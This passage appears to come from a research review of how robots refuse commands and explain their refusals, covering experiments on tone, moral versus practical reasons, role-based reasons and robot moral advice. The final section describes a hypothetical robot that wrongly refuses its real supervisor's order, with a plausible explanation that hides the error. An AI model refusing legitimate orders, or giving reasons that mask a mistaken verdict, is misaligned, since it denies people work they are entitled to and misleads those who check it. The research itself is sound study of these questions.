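Part of this criticism no longer applies to later systems. Developers now train language models on people's judgements of their answers as well as on predicting text. These models can state relevant principles and apply them to unscripted situations. Most frontier models passed most of the LUDIUS safety episodes, which requires more than copying phrases from similar conversations.

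The objection about justification still partly holds. A current model can cite a principle, but that doesn't prove the principle determined its decision. A robot also needs facts about the particular ward, such as whether Dana's loan has expired, which general training can't supply.

The point about persuasion applies to all robots, however they produce sentences. DIARC used explicit representations, yet it could still ask which student a speaker wanted it to punch. Briggs and colleagues therefore want robots to model how people will interpret a sentence before saying it. *Words Like Knives* found in 2025 that language models had trouble with this, consistently overestimating how good a message would make the listener feel.

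Briggs and colleagues based their warning partly on an experiment about tone. In videos, a Pepper robot is teaching two people the board game Battleship when one of them leaves to take a call. The other asks the robot either to give a hint or to look for money in the absent player's wallet. The robot either replies with a mild question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me…?") or rebukes the player, saying the request is wrong.

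The 58 participants found the rebuke much too harsh for the hint, and it made them like the robot less. There was weaker evidence that they found the mild question too soft for the wallet, and that reply didn't clearly make them like the robot less. A robot that isn't sure how serious a request is may therefore do better with the milder reply. Neither reply suggested that the robot would comply, and which reply it gave didn't change how wrong people thought the request was.

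### Which reason people want to hear

In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues asked people which reasons a robot should give when it has several good ones for refusing a command. In their videos, someone tells a small Nao robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup is empty or contains water or hot coffee. Pushing the cup would be somewhat hard for the robot, and throwing it accurately would be almost impossible, so the robot has both a moral and a practical reason to refuse.

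Each of the 97 participants saw three requests and picked the best of four replies to each, giving 291 choices:

| Reply | Choices |
|---|---|
| The moral reason only | 132 |
| Both reasons | 126 |
| No reason | 20 |
| The practical reason only | 13 |

The moral reason was in 89% of the chosen replies. Participants were split almost evenly on whether to add the practical reason, regardless of how wrong or difficult the request was. Some felt that mentioning poor aim weakened the moral objection. Others wanted to know the robot's limits, or thought that hearing about them would discourage the speaker from asking again. Participants considered even the requests with an empty cup fairly wrong, so the results may not apply to harmless requests.

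These preferences conflict with the order of checks in the 2015 system, which tests whether it knows how to do an action before testing whether the action is permissible. If it had no script for throwing and was asked to throw coffee at someone, it would reply, "Sorry, I do not know how to do that." Refusing would be right, but the reply would give only the practical reason, which was the least popular choice. To give the moral reason as well, the program would have to check permissibility even after the first check had failed.

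### Reasons based on a role

Wen and colleagues compared several ways for a robot to explain the same refusal. In their exam example, the reply with no reason was "I cannot give you the answer." A context-based reply added that the student was taking an exam. A role-based reply said that "a good teacher should not give their student answers", and a fourth gave both reasons.

The sample was 120 people, who each watched four videos. The robot was a subordinate, a teacher, a teammate or a friend, and each video used a different kind of reply. Participants rated how far they trusted the robot, how well they understood its decisions and how intelligent it seemed. Refusals with a reason generally did better than those without one, but the best reason depended on the robot's role:

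| Robot's role | Request | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Subordinate | Tell Riley to take out the trash | Role-based reasons did better on most measures |
| Teacher | Give a student an exam answer | Context-based reasons did better on several measures |
| Teammate | Bring Sam's toolbox | Both kinds helped about equally |
| Friend | Hide a meeting from Alex | Reasons improved only people's confidence that they understood the robot |

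Wen and colleagues suggest that the particular reasons given explain much of this pattern. Telling the speaker "I'm in the workplace" doesn't explain why the robot can't give Riley a task, but saying that Riley is its supervisor does. In the exam case, the role-based reply doesn't mention that the student is taking an exam. People may also infer from it that the robot would give away the answers if it weren't the student's teacher. In the case of the friend, hiding important information may have seemed so obviously wrong that people needed no further reason.

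Before speaking, a robot could check for such misleading suggestions by working out whether it would still refuse without the fact it plans to cite. If a separate rule against helping people cheat would still apply, the robot should mention that rule and not base the refusal on its role alone. Wen and colleagues propose this kind of reasoning for future robots, but their program doesn't do it.

All the reasons in this experiment came from norms about roles, although people often describe such work as comparing roles with norms. The program had already found a rule that forbade the action, and the replies gave different parts of that rule.

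### Using role-based language to influence people

Other experiments compare role-based and norm-based language more directly, but they test whether a robot can influence a *person's* behaviour. Wen, Kim and colleagues, in *Comparing Norm-Based and Role-Based Strategies for Robot Communication of Role-Grounded Moral Norms*, ran four online experiments with 316 paid workers. The workers counted words such as "a" and "the" in two old texts about trades. Between the two texts, a robot on video gave one of three messages:

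- **Norm-based:** they were "obligated to provide high quality data" if they accepted payment.
- **Role-based:** a good paid research participant helps researchers by providing high-quality data.
- **Control:** thanks, with no moral reminder.

The researchers expected the norm-based reminder to work better in such a short encounter, but it didn't clearly improve anything in any of the four experiments. The role-based reminder improved accuracy in one experiment, in which people answered questions about their attitudes to paid work between the reminder and the second text. In another, it improved people's attitude to working carefully, but only when they did the second task before answering the questions again.

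These were the only two effects in 16 comparisons. Wen and colleagues suggest that reflection and practice make role-based language more effective, but acknowledge that some of their findings could be false positives. The questionnaire also repeatedly mentioned being paid to do a job, which resembled the role-based reminder and may have strengthened its effect.

Studies of cheating give less support to robots as moral advisers. Kim, Wen and colleagues (2021) gave people advice before a die-rolling game in which they could cheat. *Investigating Robot Moral Advice to Deter Cheating Behavior* quotes the rule-based advice, which was that cheating to increase one's bonus "is morally wrong behavior". The role-based advice appealed to what a good member of the online workers' community would do. It reduced cheating when a human gave it, but none of the advice worked when a robot gave it. Three further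 studies by Kim, Wen and colleagues (2023) did not find a robot's moral advice effective either. Role-based advice may work better for some decisions than others, since in a laboratory experiment it persuaded students to donate more lottery tickets to charity than rule-based advice did.

Ratings of explanations cannot show whether a robot's verdicts are correct. In the exam video, the robot refuses whichever reason it gives, so a change in the ratings reflects the wording, not the verdict. An actor reading the same lines, with no program behind them, might have received the same ratings. The studies of accuracy and cheating are even less relevant to the robot's own obligations, because the robot never receives a request that it must accept or refuse.

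An experiment could separate the effect of a robot's decision from that of its explanation by including robots that refuse wrongly. One robot could refuse an order from a stranger, and another could refuse an order from its real supervisor, with both saying that a good team member takes orders only from its supervisor. Participants would know who the supervisor was in one version of the experiment but not in the other. If they trusted the robot that wrongly refused as much as the other robot only when they didn't know, the explanation would be hiding a mistake that they could otherwise have caught.
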